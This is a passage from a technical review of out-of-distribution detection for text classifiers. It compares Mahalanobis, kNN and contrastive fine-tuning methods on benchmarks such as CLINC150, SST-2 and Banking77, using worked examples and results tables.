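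A detector that uses a single mean for all the data can miss an outlier. Suppose two equally common classes are centred on (6, 0) and (0, 6), with a variance of 1 in every direction within each class. The point (3, 3) is far from both centres, at a squared distance of 18, but it is the mean of all the data, so the detector would give it a score of 0.

Classes share one covariance matrix mainly because each class has too few texts to estimate its own. CLINC150 has 100 training requests per intent, while the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa produce vectors of 768 numbers. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer texts than dimensions has no inverse, so 150 separate matrices could not be inverted, but the 15,000 requests together are enough to estimate one shared matrix. Zhou and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the ordinary inverse does not. However, it gives no weight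 to directions in which the fitting sample does not vary, so a text's departure in those directions adds nothing to its score.

### Nearest neighbours

For a Gaussian, the log density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The score therefore ranks texts well only to the extent that the ID embeddings form roughly Gaussian clouds of similar shape. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score avoids this assumption. It stores the ID vectors and measures the distance from the new vector to the k-th closest of them:

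$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Here $z(x)$ is the embedding rescaled to length 1, and $z_{(k)}$ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the rescaled ID vectors. In the two-class example, the point (3, 3) becomes (0.71, 0.71), about 0.77 from the rescaled centre of either class. Its kNN score is high because few ID texts lie between the two classes, and computing the score requires no class labels.

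The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. With k = 1, the kNN score therefore gives the same ranking as another score that Zhou and colleagues tested, a text's highest cosine similarity to any stored text.

Uppaal and colleagues found that k = 1 consistently worked best. For fine-tuned newsgroup classifiers, performance held up until k reached the number of texts in a class, between 400 and 600. Beyond that, even a typical post's k-th neighbour belongs to a different class, so the k-th neighbour is distant for familiar and unfamiliar posts alike. A very small k is risky when nobody has checked the stored sample, because one stray OOD text can give every similar input a low score.

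The kNN score also takes more computing resources. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that comparing each input with individual stored examples can become computationally demanding for large datasets. For CLINC150, a detector would store 15,000 vectors of 768 numbers, or 11.5 million numbers. The Mahalanobis score needs about 0.7 million for its means and covariance matrix, and adding more texts for the same classes does not increase that total.

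Neither the Mahalanobis score nor the kNN score is better in every case. Uppaal and colleagues tested both on RoBERTa without fine-tuning. With IMDB as the ID data and SST-2 as OOD, 0.4% of the OOD texts were misclassified as ID using Mahalanobis and 21.0% using kNN. When the OOD texts came from unfamiliar classes in the same news collection as the ID data, kNN had an AUROC of 81.6 and Mahalanobis 55.0, barely above chance.

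### Using all twelve layers

Xu and colleagues asked which layer's embeddings a detector should use when it has neither labels nor OOD examples. In the first of two tests, the ID data were film reviews from SST, the source of SST-2, and the OOD texts came from 20 Newsgroups, image captions and two collections of sentence pairs. In the second, the ID data were CLINC150's supported requests, with the intent labels removed, and the OOD texts were its unsupported requests.

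They gave the vectors from one layer at a time to a one-class support vector machine. This older method learns a boundary around a single set of examples and lets a small share of them fall outside. The table shows the AUROC for five of BERT's layers, of which layer 12 is the nearest to the output.

| Layer | SST, first token | SST, average | CLINC150, first token | CLINC150, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
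| 12 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 61.5 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 87.7 | 52.1 | 56.6 | 55.4 |
| 7 | 85.8 | 59.2 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 60.9 | 64.6 |

The top layer was best for film reviews, but for the requests it was layer 7 with the first token and layer 1 with the average. Earlier studies had found that BERT's lower layers mostly capture surface features such as word choice, its middle layers syntax and its upper layers meaning. An OOD text could differ from the ID data in any of these respects, so an operator without OOD examples cannot know in advance which layer to choose.

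Joining all 12 layers into one vector would avoid the choice, but it would have 9,216 numbers, and the covariance matrix would be enormous. Xu and colleagues instead computed one squared Mahalanobis distance per layer, using that layer's own mean $\hat c_\ell$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_\ell$:

$$M_\ell(x) = \big(f_\ell(x)-\hat c_\ell\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(f_\ell(x)-\hat c_\ell\big), \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,12$$

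where $f_\ell(x)$ is the text's vector at layer $\ell$. This turns each text into 12 numbers. A one-class support vector machine then learns a weight $w_\ell$ for each layer from the ID texts alone, and the OOD score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell w_\ell M_\ell(x)$. (The optimisation problem in the paper has a trivial solution in which every weight is zero and all texts get the same score, so the software must have solved a slightly different problem.)

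They also tried two ways of tuning the model on the ID texts, without task labels, before computing the distances. In-domain masked language modelling continues BERT's original training on the ID texts, hiding words and training the model to fill them in. The other method trains the model to distinguish ID texts from an equal number of sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives the AUROC for each variant.

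| Method | SST, BERT | SST, RoBERTa | CLINC150, BERT | CLINC150, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 92.7 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| Euclidean distance at 12 layers | 90.1 | 99.5 | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance at 12 layers | 93.3 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| With masked language modelling | 93.6 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
| With public-text classification | 97.0 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
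| With both | 98.1 | 99.9 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

With RoBERTa, even Euclidean distance reached an AUROC of 99.5 on the film-review test before any tuning. The OOD texts in that test all come from other tasks, whereas CLINC150's unsupported requests resemble the supported ones. On CLINC150, scaling each direction by its spread helped most, raising RoBERTa's AUROC from 56.9 to 78.6, and the two tuning methods together added another 5.8 points.

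A score of 84.4 still leaves many errors. Unsupported requests made up 18% of the test, and the best system's area under the precision-recall curve for finding them was 59.9. All the detectors that Xu and colleagues compared on individual examples accepted "what oil is best for chicken", probably because CLINC150 has a recipe intent that includes requests about cooking chicken. The single-layer detector also accepted a request for help with algebra that begins "can you tell me how to", as many supported requests do, but the 12-layer detector rejected it.

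Training against public text introduces outliers of a sort, although Xu and colleagues chose them without reference to the test. On the film-review test, these outliers may overlap with the OOD data, because one of the OOD sources, RTE, contains text from Wikipedia. Such overlap cannot explain the gain on CLINC150, whose unsupported requests do not resemble encyclopedia text. The public-text classifier detected OOD text poorly when used directly, with an AUROC of 62.1 on CLINC150 for RoBERTa, so the benefit came from how its training changed the embeddings.

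### Distance after training on intents

A digital assistant usually does have labelled requests to train on. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify intents and compared the Mahalanobis score with MSP on the same classifier. They used CLINC150 and two similar datasets, ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD has 12 intents, and its OOD requests are mainly subjective, vague or emotional. SNIPS has only seven intents, so they repeatedly split these at random, using about three quarters of the data as ID and the rest as OOD.

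| Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| ROSTD | 99.3 | 99.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| SNIPS | 95.3 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 11.2 |

The improvement on SNIPS is uncertain, because the result depended heavily on how the intents were split. On CLINC150, an AUROC of 98.4 is far above the 84.4 that Xu and colleagues reached without labels. Training on the intents probably accounts for most of that difference, though fine-tuning does not help with every kind of shift.

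Podolskiy and colleagues looked for the reason in the geometry of the embeddings. After fine-tuning, the centres of CLINC150's 150 intents were almost exactly perpendicular to one another and about equally far from the origin, and most requests lay close to the centre of their own intent. The ID data therefore occupied roughly 150 of the embedding's 768 or more dimensions. They rewrote the squared distance as a sum over the data's principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which it varies, ordered from most variable to least:

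$$s(x) = \min_c \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i(x,c)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $y_i(x,c)$ is the text's displacement from class centre $c$ along component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the ID data along that component. A displacement of 0.5 adds 0.06 to the score where the variance is 4, but 25 where the variance is 0.01. Along the low-variance components, supported requests stayed very close to a class centre, unlike unsupported requests.

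This also explains why a single mean, which could fail badly in two dimensions, worked nearly as well as one mean per intent. If an unsupported request stands out mainly along directions where supported requests vary little, the detector can measure from any intent's centre with similar results. Omitting the high-variance components gave about the same performance as the full distance, while Euclidean distance was much worse. Reducing the training data affected the single-mean version less than the version with one mean per intent.

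The Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP depends on the embeddings. On SNIPS, a small convolutional network built on GloVe word vectors had an AUROC of 93.7 with MSP but 87.1 with the Mahalanobis score. Even with RoBERTa, the detector wrongly accepted requests close in meaning to a supported intent, such as "read my friend's text message", which resembles CLINC150's intent for sending text messages. Some other apparent errors were labeling mistakes in the dataset, such as an ordinary question about today's weather that is labeled unsupported even though CLINC150 has a weather intent.

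### A comparison of eight scores

Intent datasets mostly test semantic shift. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, compared eight scores on both kinds of shift, using RoBERTa-base classifiers fine-tuned on the ID data. None of the scores requires retraining the classifier. They included MSP, energy and kNN, but not the plain Mahalanobis distance. The most similar score to it was virtual-logit matching (ViM), which measures how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the ID data and uses the result as the logit of an extra "unknown" class.

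The table gives the AUROC for four of the scores. Each of the first two rows is an average over six pairs of datasets. In the last three rows, the ID data are short headlines from seven classes of HuffPost news.

| OOD data | MSP | Energy | kNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics outside the training set (semantic) | 93.0 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 98.1 |
| Reviews from another source | 81.9 | 81.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
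| Ten other HuffPost classes | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 89.2 |
| Random words drawn from the ID headlines | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 60.7 |

Energy improved on MSP for semantic shift but not for background shift, where kNN and ViM scored about ten points higher than both. This fits the argument that a classifier's confidence depends mainly on semantic features. The embedding evidently contains background information that the final layer does not use.

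The six background pairs, from SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, are the same ones Arora and colleagues used to test perplexity. Perplexity averaged 92.8 there, almost the same as kNN here, but the two methods did poorly on different pairs. With IMDB as the ID data and Yelp as OOD, perplexity scored 77.9 and kNN 97.5. With SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, perplexity scored 97.9 and kNN 87.2. The comparison is rough, because the same method, MSP, averaged about 12 points more in Baran's experiments than in Arora's. But it suggests that combining distance with perplexity could detect more OOD text than either alone.

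ViM was more erratic than kNN. With a news classifier trained on headlines averaging ten words, ViM scored 90.6 on long IMDB reviews, below MSP's 96.6 and kNN's 99.8. Baran and colleagues suggest that ViM may perform poorly when a model trained on short texts receives long ones.

No method detected the random headlines well. Baran and colleagues made them by shuffling words within each news category, so a fake sports headline contained sports vocabulary in no meaningful order. A person would notice this immediately, but kNN's AUROC was only 67.6. The fine-tuned classifier seems to have relied mostly on which words were present, and a distance score cannot detect differences in word order that the embedding does not represent.

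Baran and colleagues used each method with the settings recommended in its original paper, which were mostly chosen for images, so careful tuning might change the ranking of methods with similar results.

### Larger and newer embedding models

Liu and colleagues repeated the distance tests on the original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. When the OOD texts came from different datasets, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of at least 99.1 at every size. They also treated half of the intents in each of two CLINC150 domains, banking and travel, as OOD. On travel requests, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 89.5 with the smallest model to 95.9 with the largest, and FPR95 fell from 68.0% to 18.2%.

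With the largest model, a score based on cosine similarity did even better, with an FPR95 of 7.6% on travel requests. Cosine similarity often works poorly on the embeddings of BERT-like models because these embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so even those of unrelated texts point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues argue that LLaMA's embeddings are spread more evenly, so direction alone is informative. With the 7-billion-parameter model, however, Mahalanobis distance was slightly better in both domains.

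Two benchmarks from 2025 tested simple detectors on a wider range of embeddings, including those from Llama 3 models and OpenAI's commercial embedding models. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) found that results depended largely on the quality of the embeddings, and that detectors based on deep learning had no advantage over older methods such as kNN. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined eight embedding models with eight detectors and found kNN among the most reliable at default settings. Its task was harder in one respect, because the detectors learned from unsorted data in which about 3% of the texts were anomalies.

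Results in Cao's benchmark depended strongly on the kind of anomaly. The best combination had an AUROC of 96.4 for email spam and 95.4 for false claims about COVID-19, but only 64.2 for hate speech and 55.9 for offensive tweets. The last figure is imprecise because the dataset contained only 21 offensive tweets. Spam formed compact groups away from ordinary messages, while hate speech was scattered among other posts on the same subjects. A general-purpose embedding mostly represents a text's topic, which hateful and harmless posts can share. Safety filters built on embeddings have the same problem. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that kNN reached an AUROC of about 80 to 84 on toxicity benchmarks, but its FPR95 typically exceeded 80%.

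The embedding models named in both 2025 benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may separate such texts better. But larger embeddings are not always necessary. On email spam, Cao and colleagues found that the small model MiniLM performed about as well as OpenAI's and Llama's. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tested ways to detect questions that a question-answering system should decline because its fixed document collection does not cover them. On some datasets, keeping only the most informative components of each question's embedding gave accuracy at least comparable to running kNN on all 768 dimensions.

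## Contrastive fine-tuning

A distance score depends on the embeddings a model provides, and ordinary fine-tuning does little to arrange them for this purpose. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y_i$ of each text in a batch of $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

This loss can be very low even if the embeddings of one class are widely scattered, as long as they lie on the correct side of the boundary. Contrastive fine-tuning adds a second loss that pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The hypothesis is that tighter clusters leave more empty space where unknown inputs can be detected.

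Suppose each embedding is a single number, the two classes are centred on 0 and 10, and an unknown text lies at 5. If each class has a standard deviation of 3, the unknown text is 1.7 standard deviations from both centres and looks unremarkable. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, the text is 10 standard deviations from both centres.

The example assumes that the unknown text stays at 5. But fine-tuning changes the whole network, so it also moves the embeddings of unknown texts, and no OOD examples are available to train the network to place them in the empty space. Zhou and colleagues expected the known classes to substitute for those examples. During training, each class serves as OOD data for the others, and features that separate the known classes may also separate unknown inputs from all of them.

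### The two losses

Zhou and colleagues tried two contrastive losses. The supervised contrastive loss compares the directions of embeddings. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of text $i$ rescaled to length 1, $A(i)$ the other texts in the batch, and $P(i)$ those among them with the same label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

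The product $z_i\cdot z_p$ is the cosine similarity of two texts, and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 0.3. The loss is low when a text is much more similar to its own class than to the rest of the batch.

If a text has one same-class partner and one text from another class, and all three point in exactly the same direction, the first text's loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the other-class text is perpendicular instead, the loss is only 0.035. The gradient that pushes the two classes apart is then about 7% of its size in the first case, so training does little to separate them further.

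The margin-based loss uses the squared Euclidean distance $D_{ij}=\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$ between the original embeddings $h_i$ and $h_j$, which have $d$ dimensions each. $N(i)$ contains the texts in the batch with a different label from text $i$, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero:

$$L_{\text{positive}} = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}D_{ij}$$

$$L_{\text{negative}} = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}(\xi-D_{ij})_+$$

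$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{L_{\text{positive}}+L_{\text{negative}}}{dM}$$

The positive term penalises any distance within a class. The negative term penalises two texts from different classes only if their squared distance is below the margin $\xi$. Without OOD data, a developer has no good way to choose $\xi$, so Zhou and colleagues set it separately for each batch, to the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class:

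$$\xi = \max_{i}\max_{j\in P(i)}D_{ij}$$

For example, take a one-dimensional batch with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 3 and 4.

- The squared distance is 4 within class A and 1 within class B, so the margin is 4.
- Each text has one partner, so the positive term is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10.
- The only pair from different classes inside the margin is 2 and 3, with a squared distance of 1 and a shortfall of 3. Each of these two texts averages that shortfall with a zero for the other text in the opposite class, so the negative term is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.
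- The loss is (10 + 3)/4 = 3.25.

If training moves the texts to 0, 1, 4 and 5, the margin shrinks to 1, the positive term falls to 4 and the negative term to 0, which gives a loss of 1. From then on, only the positive term has an effect, and it pulls the texts in each class together until they coincide.

With the adaptive margin, shrinking all the embeddings lowers the loss without reducing the overlap between classes. For example, halving every position in the original batch cuts the loss from 3.25 to 0.81. The loss would be zero if every text had the same embedding. Training therefore also needs the cross-entropy loss, because no classifier can separate identical embeddings.

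The training loop combines the two objectives:

1. Draw a batch of 32 labelled ID texts.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss and one of the contrastive losses, and add them as $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}$, with $\lambda = 2$ in the main experiments.
3. Update the model's parameters to reduce the sum.
4. At regular intervals, fit the detector to a separate ID validation set and evaluate both the classifier and the detector on it.
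5. After 10 passes through the training data, keep the version that did best on the validation set.

Zhou and colleagues chose the settings by classification performance and contrastive loss on ID validation data, so no OOD text influenced the training. They also used the validation set to estimate the class means and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis score. For SST-2, this set has 872 reviews, fewer than the 1,024 dimensions of a RoBERTa-large embedding, so the score needs a pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix.

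### Twelve combinations of loss and score

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on SST-2, IMDB, TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups. The OOD texts came from datasets for other tasks, including image captions, sentences from a translation dataset and the sentence pairs in MNLI and RTE. The researchers combined three kinds of training (cross-entropy alone or with one of the two contrastive losses) with four OOD scores, and ran each combination with five random seeds. The table gives averages over the four ID datasets, in percent.

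| Score | AUROC, cross-entropy only | AUROC, with supervised contrastive | AUROC, with margin-based | FPR95, cross-entropy only | FPR95, with supervised contrastive | FPR95, with margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.1 | 90.4 | 93.0 | 35.0 | 46.3 | 33.7 |
| Energy | 94.0 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 34.7 | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest cosine similarity | 98.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 3.8 |

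The margin-based loss cut the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7%, while the supervised contrastive loss raised it to 10.5%. The margin-based loss hardly helped MSP and lowered its AUROC by about a point. Almost all of its benefit came with the distance scores, which use the embeddings that the loss rearranges.

With the Mahalanobis score, about four-fifths of the average improvement comes from SST-2, where FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6% and the share of newsgroup posts accepted as film reviews fell from 39.5% to zero. On IMDB, FPR95 was already 0.7% and fell to zero. For the newsgroup classifier, average FPR95 fell only from 7.3% to 6.0%, and it rose slightly for four of the seven OOD sources. Zhou and colleagues describe their results as "near-perfect" detection, but this description fits three of the four datasets.

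The margin-based loss also helped other models. Average FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score fell from 21.5% to 8.1% for BERT-base, from 13.3% to 3.9% for BERT-large and from 9.3% to 2.0% for RoBERTa-base. With the added loss, BERT-base did nearly as well as RoBERTa-large did without it.

None of this cost the classifiers any noticeable accuracy on ID texts:

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups |
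|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 96.4 | 95.3 | 97.7 | 93.6 |
| With supervised contrastive | 96.3 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| With margin-based | 96.3 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 93.9 |

An operator could therefore use one model for both classification and detection. But all the OOD texts in this experiment came from other tasks, which makes them easier to detect. Uppaal and colleagues later questioned whether detecting such texts requires fine-tuning.

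### Why the margin-based loss did better

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to gradients. The supervised contrastive loss stops pushing classes apart once they are moderately distinct, but detection works better when they are as far apart as possible.

This explanation is incomplete, because the margin-based loss also stops pushing the classes apart. In the worked batch, its negative term reached zero once the distance between the two classes exceeded the margin, but the loss continues to pull each class together. The compactness of the classes is probably the better explanation, and Zhou and colleagues also emphasise it in their summary of the results. Removing the positive and negative terms one at a time could test this, but they did not report such an experiment.

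They also found that the form of the loss mattered much more than its measure of distance. The supervised contrastive loss uses cosine similarity, while the margin-based loss uses Euclidean distance. To test whether this explained the difference in results, they retrained the models with other distances in the margin-based loss. With the Mahalanobis score, average FPR95 was 1.7% for squared Euclidean distance, 2.8% for L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences in each dimension) and 3.0% for cosine distance. All three were far below the 10.5% of the supervised contrastive loss.

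### When the unknown class comes from the same dataset

Zhou and colleagues also compared the losses on new classes from the same dataset, where MSP had done much worse than on texts from other tasks. They removed one randomly chosen class from TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups, trained on the remaining classes and used the removed class as OOD data. They averaged the results over five trials.

| Training and score | TREC-10, AUROC | TREC-10, FPR95 | 20 Newsgroups, AUROC | 20 Newsgroups, FPR95 |
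|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 73.7 | 56.5 | 76.4 | 80.7 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 75.5 | 56.1 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| Margin-based, MSP | 64.1 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 82.0 |
| Margin-based, Mahalanobis | 76.6 | 61.3 | 78.5 | 72.7 |

No combination reached an AUROC of 80. The margin-based loss improved the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by only about one point, and on TREC-10 it made the detector accept more of the unknown questions. Even the best newsgroup detector accepted nearly three quarters of the posts from the missing group. A detector that almost never confuses film reviews with newsgroup posts can still miss most posts on a new subject.

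The original hypothesis can fail when an unseen class closely resembles a training class. For example, 20 Newsgroups has separate groups for PC hardware and Mac hardware. If the Mac group is left out of training, nothing requires the network to represent the difference between the two kinds of computer. The contrastive loss may even train it to ignore such details, since the loss rewards placing all PC hardware posts at the same point. A post about a Mac may then land inside the PC cluster, even if there is plenty of empty space around that cluster.

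### Supervised contrastive learning for intents

Digital assistants routinely face this harder problem, because unsupported requests often resemble supported ones. In *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2021) applied the supervised contrastive loss to CLINC150. They trained for up to 100 passes through the data with the contrastive loss, then up to 10 with cross-entropy.

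A dataset with 150 intents presents a practical difficulty. The loss needs at least two texts from the same class in a batch, but in a random batch of 50 requests, about 72% would have no partner. Zeng and colleagues therefore created an artificial partner for each request. They computed the direction $g$ in which a small change to the request's input representation $x$ would raise the cross-entropy loss fastest, and moved a short distance $\epsilon$ that way:

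$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The altered version keeps the original label, so the contrastive loss pulls it back towards the original request. This trains the network to keep a request in its cluster even after the change most likely to cause a misclassification.

Zeng and colleagues' main measure was OOD F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of OOD inputs caught). Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold. With BERT and a Mahalanobis-based detector, contrastive training raised OOD F1 from 66.2 to 68.0 and recall from 64.2% to 66.8%, so the detector still missed about a third of the unsupported requests. Accuracy on supported requests rose slightly, from 88.1% to 89.0%. They set the threshold using F1 on validation data that included 100 unsupported requests, so the threshold may have benefited from OOD examples.

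Contrastive training made the clusters tighter, reducing the average variance within an intent by about a fifth with BERT. It also helped an LSTM network, most when labelled data were scarce. The LSTM's OOD F1 rose from 42.2 to 50.1 with 10% of the training data, and from 61.1 to 64.4 with half.

The order of training also mattered. With cross-entropy alone, the LSTM had an OOD F1 of 65.2. Contrastive training followed by cross-entropy raised it to 67.7, and using both losses together raised it to 67.3. Cross-entropy followed by contrastive training lowered it to 63.4, and accuracy on supported requests fell by four points. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the contrastive stage, which moved the embeddings after the classifier had learned how they correspond to labels.

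In *One Stone, Four Birds*, Wang and Mine (2024) compared the two losses more directly by using the same Mahalanobis score after each. They held out about a quarter of the intents in CLINC150, SNIPS and Banking77, which contains about 13,000 bank customer questions covering 77 intents. They created partners by passing each text through the network twice with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, so the two embeddings differ slightly.

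| Dataset | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Banking77 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| SNIPS | 96.6 | 97.4 |

The gains are consistent but less than one point each. Wang and Mine used OOD validation texts to decide when to stop training in both cases, which keeps the comparison fair but makes both sets of scores optimistic for a deployed system. The AUROCs are far above those for the missing newsgroups and question types. An intent is usually a narrow request in one short sentence, while a newsgroup contains long, rambling posts, so the difficulty of separating classes within a dataset can vary between datasets.

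It is unclear why the supervised contrastive loss helped here but harmed detection in most of the earlier experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The artificial partners cannot fully explain this, because the loss also raised FPR95 for the two film-review classifiers, where almost every text already has several partners in its batch. The type of OOD data may matter more. Zeng, Wang and Mine tested requests from the same domain or collection, while Zhou and colleagues reported results for this loss only on texts from other tasks.

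### Pulling together only the nearest neighbours

In *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022) questioned whether each class should form one tight cluster. Tightening the clusters helps if unknown inputs lie between the known classes, but these inputs may also lie between parts of the same class.

Suppose an assistant has a single "book travel" intent, and its embeddings lie on a line, with flight requests at 0 and hotel requests at 10. A rental-car request, which the assistant doesn't support, lies at 5, so it is 5 away from the nearest supported request. If training pulls the whole intent together, moving flights to 4 and hotels to 6, the rental-car request, still at 5, is only 1 away from both and looks in-distribution. Pulling flights only towards other flights and hotels only towards other hotels would have kept the gap between the two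 groups.

The KNN-contrastive loss therefore pulls each text only towards its $k$ nearest neighbours of the same class, $K(i)$, while still pushing it away from texts of other classes, $N(i)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kNN}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in K(i)}-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}+\sum_{q\in N(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_q/\tau}}$$

More distant texts of the same class do not appear in the formula, so the loss neither attracts nor repels them. In an appendix, Zhou, Liu and Qiu argue for a stronger effect by splitting the loss into two parts, one of which they say pushes a text away from distant members of its class. But the other part pulls the text towards them equally strongly, so the two effects cancel. The loss can therefore preserve a gap within a class, but it does not directly create one.

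Finding useful neighbours requires many more texts than a batch of 16 or 32. Zhou, Liu and Qiu used Momentum Contrast, a technique from image recognition that keeps a queue of recent embeddings. Their queue held 6,500 to 8,000 embeddings, which for CLINC150 is roughly 50 requests per intent. A slowly changing copy of the network computes the queued embeddings, so older and newer ones remain comparable.

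For detection they used the local outlier factor (LOF), which does not assume that a class forms a Gaussian cloud. It compares the density of ID texts around a new text, $\rho(x)$, with the density around each of its $k$ nearest neighbours $p$:

$$s_{\text{LOF}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p}\frac{\rho(p)}{\rho(x)}$$

The density is roughly the inverse of the average distance to nearby texts. If a new request is on average 0.4 from its neighbours, and those neighbours are on average 0.1 from their own, the densities are 2.5 and 10 and the score is 10 / 2.5 = 4. A request inside a cluster scores about 1.

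To justify abandoning the Gaussian assumption, Zhou, Liu and Qiu tested embeddings trained by Zeng's method and reported that only 57% of the classes in CLINC150 follow a Gaussian distribution. Under the procedure in their appendix, however, the 57% is a share of dimensions. They tested each of 256 dimensions separately, kept the 128 that looked most Gaussian and averaged the share that passed. The figure would probably be lower if they had counted all 256. The result suggests that the embeddings depart from the Gaussian model, but it does not show that the Mahalanobis score ranks texts badly, since a rough approximation may be good enough for ranking.

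### What the neighbours contributed

On CLINC150, the new method had an OOD F1 of 76.4. Supervised contrastive training reached 70.1 with the same LOF detector and 68.2 with a Gaussian one. Plots of the embeddings also showed the expected gaps. Requests about vaccines formed three clusters when $k$ was 5 and two when $k$ was 15.

But the large queue could explain much of the improvement, because it also supplies many more texts from other classes to push away. Zhou, Liu and Qiu themselves suggest this as the reason their method outperforms the supervised contrastive loss, and their experiment with $k$ supports it. As $k$ increased from 20 to 80, OOD F1 on CLINC150 rose and then fell, as they had predicted, but it varied by less than a point. With about 50 stored requests per intent, the largest values of $k$ should pull together nearly the whole class. If limiting the pull to near neighbours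 were the main source of the six-point gain, performance should have dropped much further at those values.

They also tested Banking77 and StackOverflow, a dataset of 20,000 titles of programming questions in 20 classes. They trained on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes and used the rest as OOD data. A competing method, adaptive decision boundaries (ADB), learns a radius around the centre of each intent and rejects requests outside it. The table shows OOD F1, and for supervised contrastive training it gives the better result of two detectors. The last column contains the scores that Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) report for the KNN-contrastive method in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*.

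| Dataset and share of classes known | Supervised contrastive | ADB | KNN-contrastive, 2022 paper | KNN-contrastive, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, 25% | 89.4 | 84.6 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
| Banking77, 50% | 80.4 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 67.2 |
| Banking77, 75% | 65.1 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 51.4 |
| StackOverflow, 25% | 89.0 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 15.3 |
| StackOverflow, 50% | 85.0 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 8.5 |
| StackOverflow, 75% | 71.7 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 7.2 |

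In the 2022 results, the KNN-contrastive method came first in every row, though often by a small margin. The choice of known intents can change the score by more than these margins. When Zhou, Liu and Qiu repeated the Banking77 test with one fixed selection of 25% of the intents, their score rose from 90.2 to 93.2.

High OOD F1 scores are also easier to get in the 25% rows, because about three quarters of the test requests there are OOD. A detector that flagged every request would have an OOD F1 of about 86, higher than ADB's score on Banking77, but it would be useless because it would reject every supported request. OOD F1 is therefore informative only alongside accuracy on the known classes.

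The 2026 scores are much lower on StackOverflow. With an OOD F1 of 15.3, the detector probably caught fewer than one in ten unknown questions. Xu, Kang and Lü do not discuss the discrepancy. They probably took their figures for several other methods from *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), which reports the same numbers, but that paper's baselines do not include the KNN-contrastive method.

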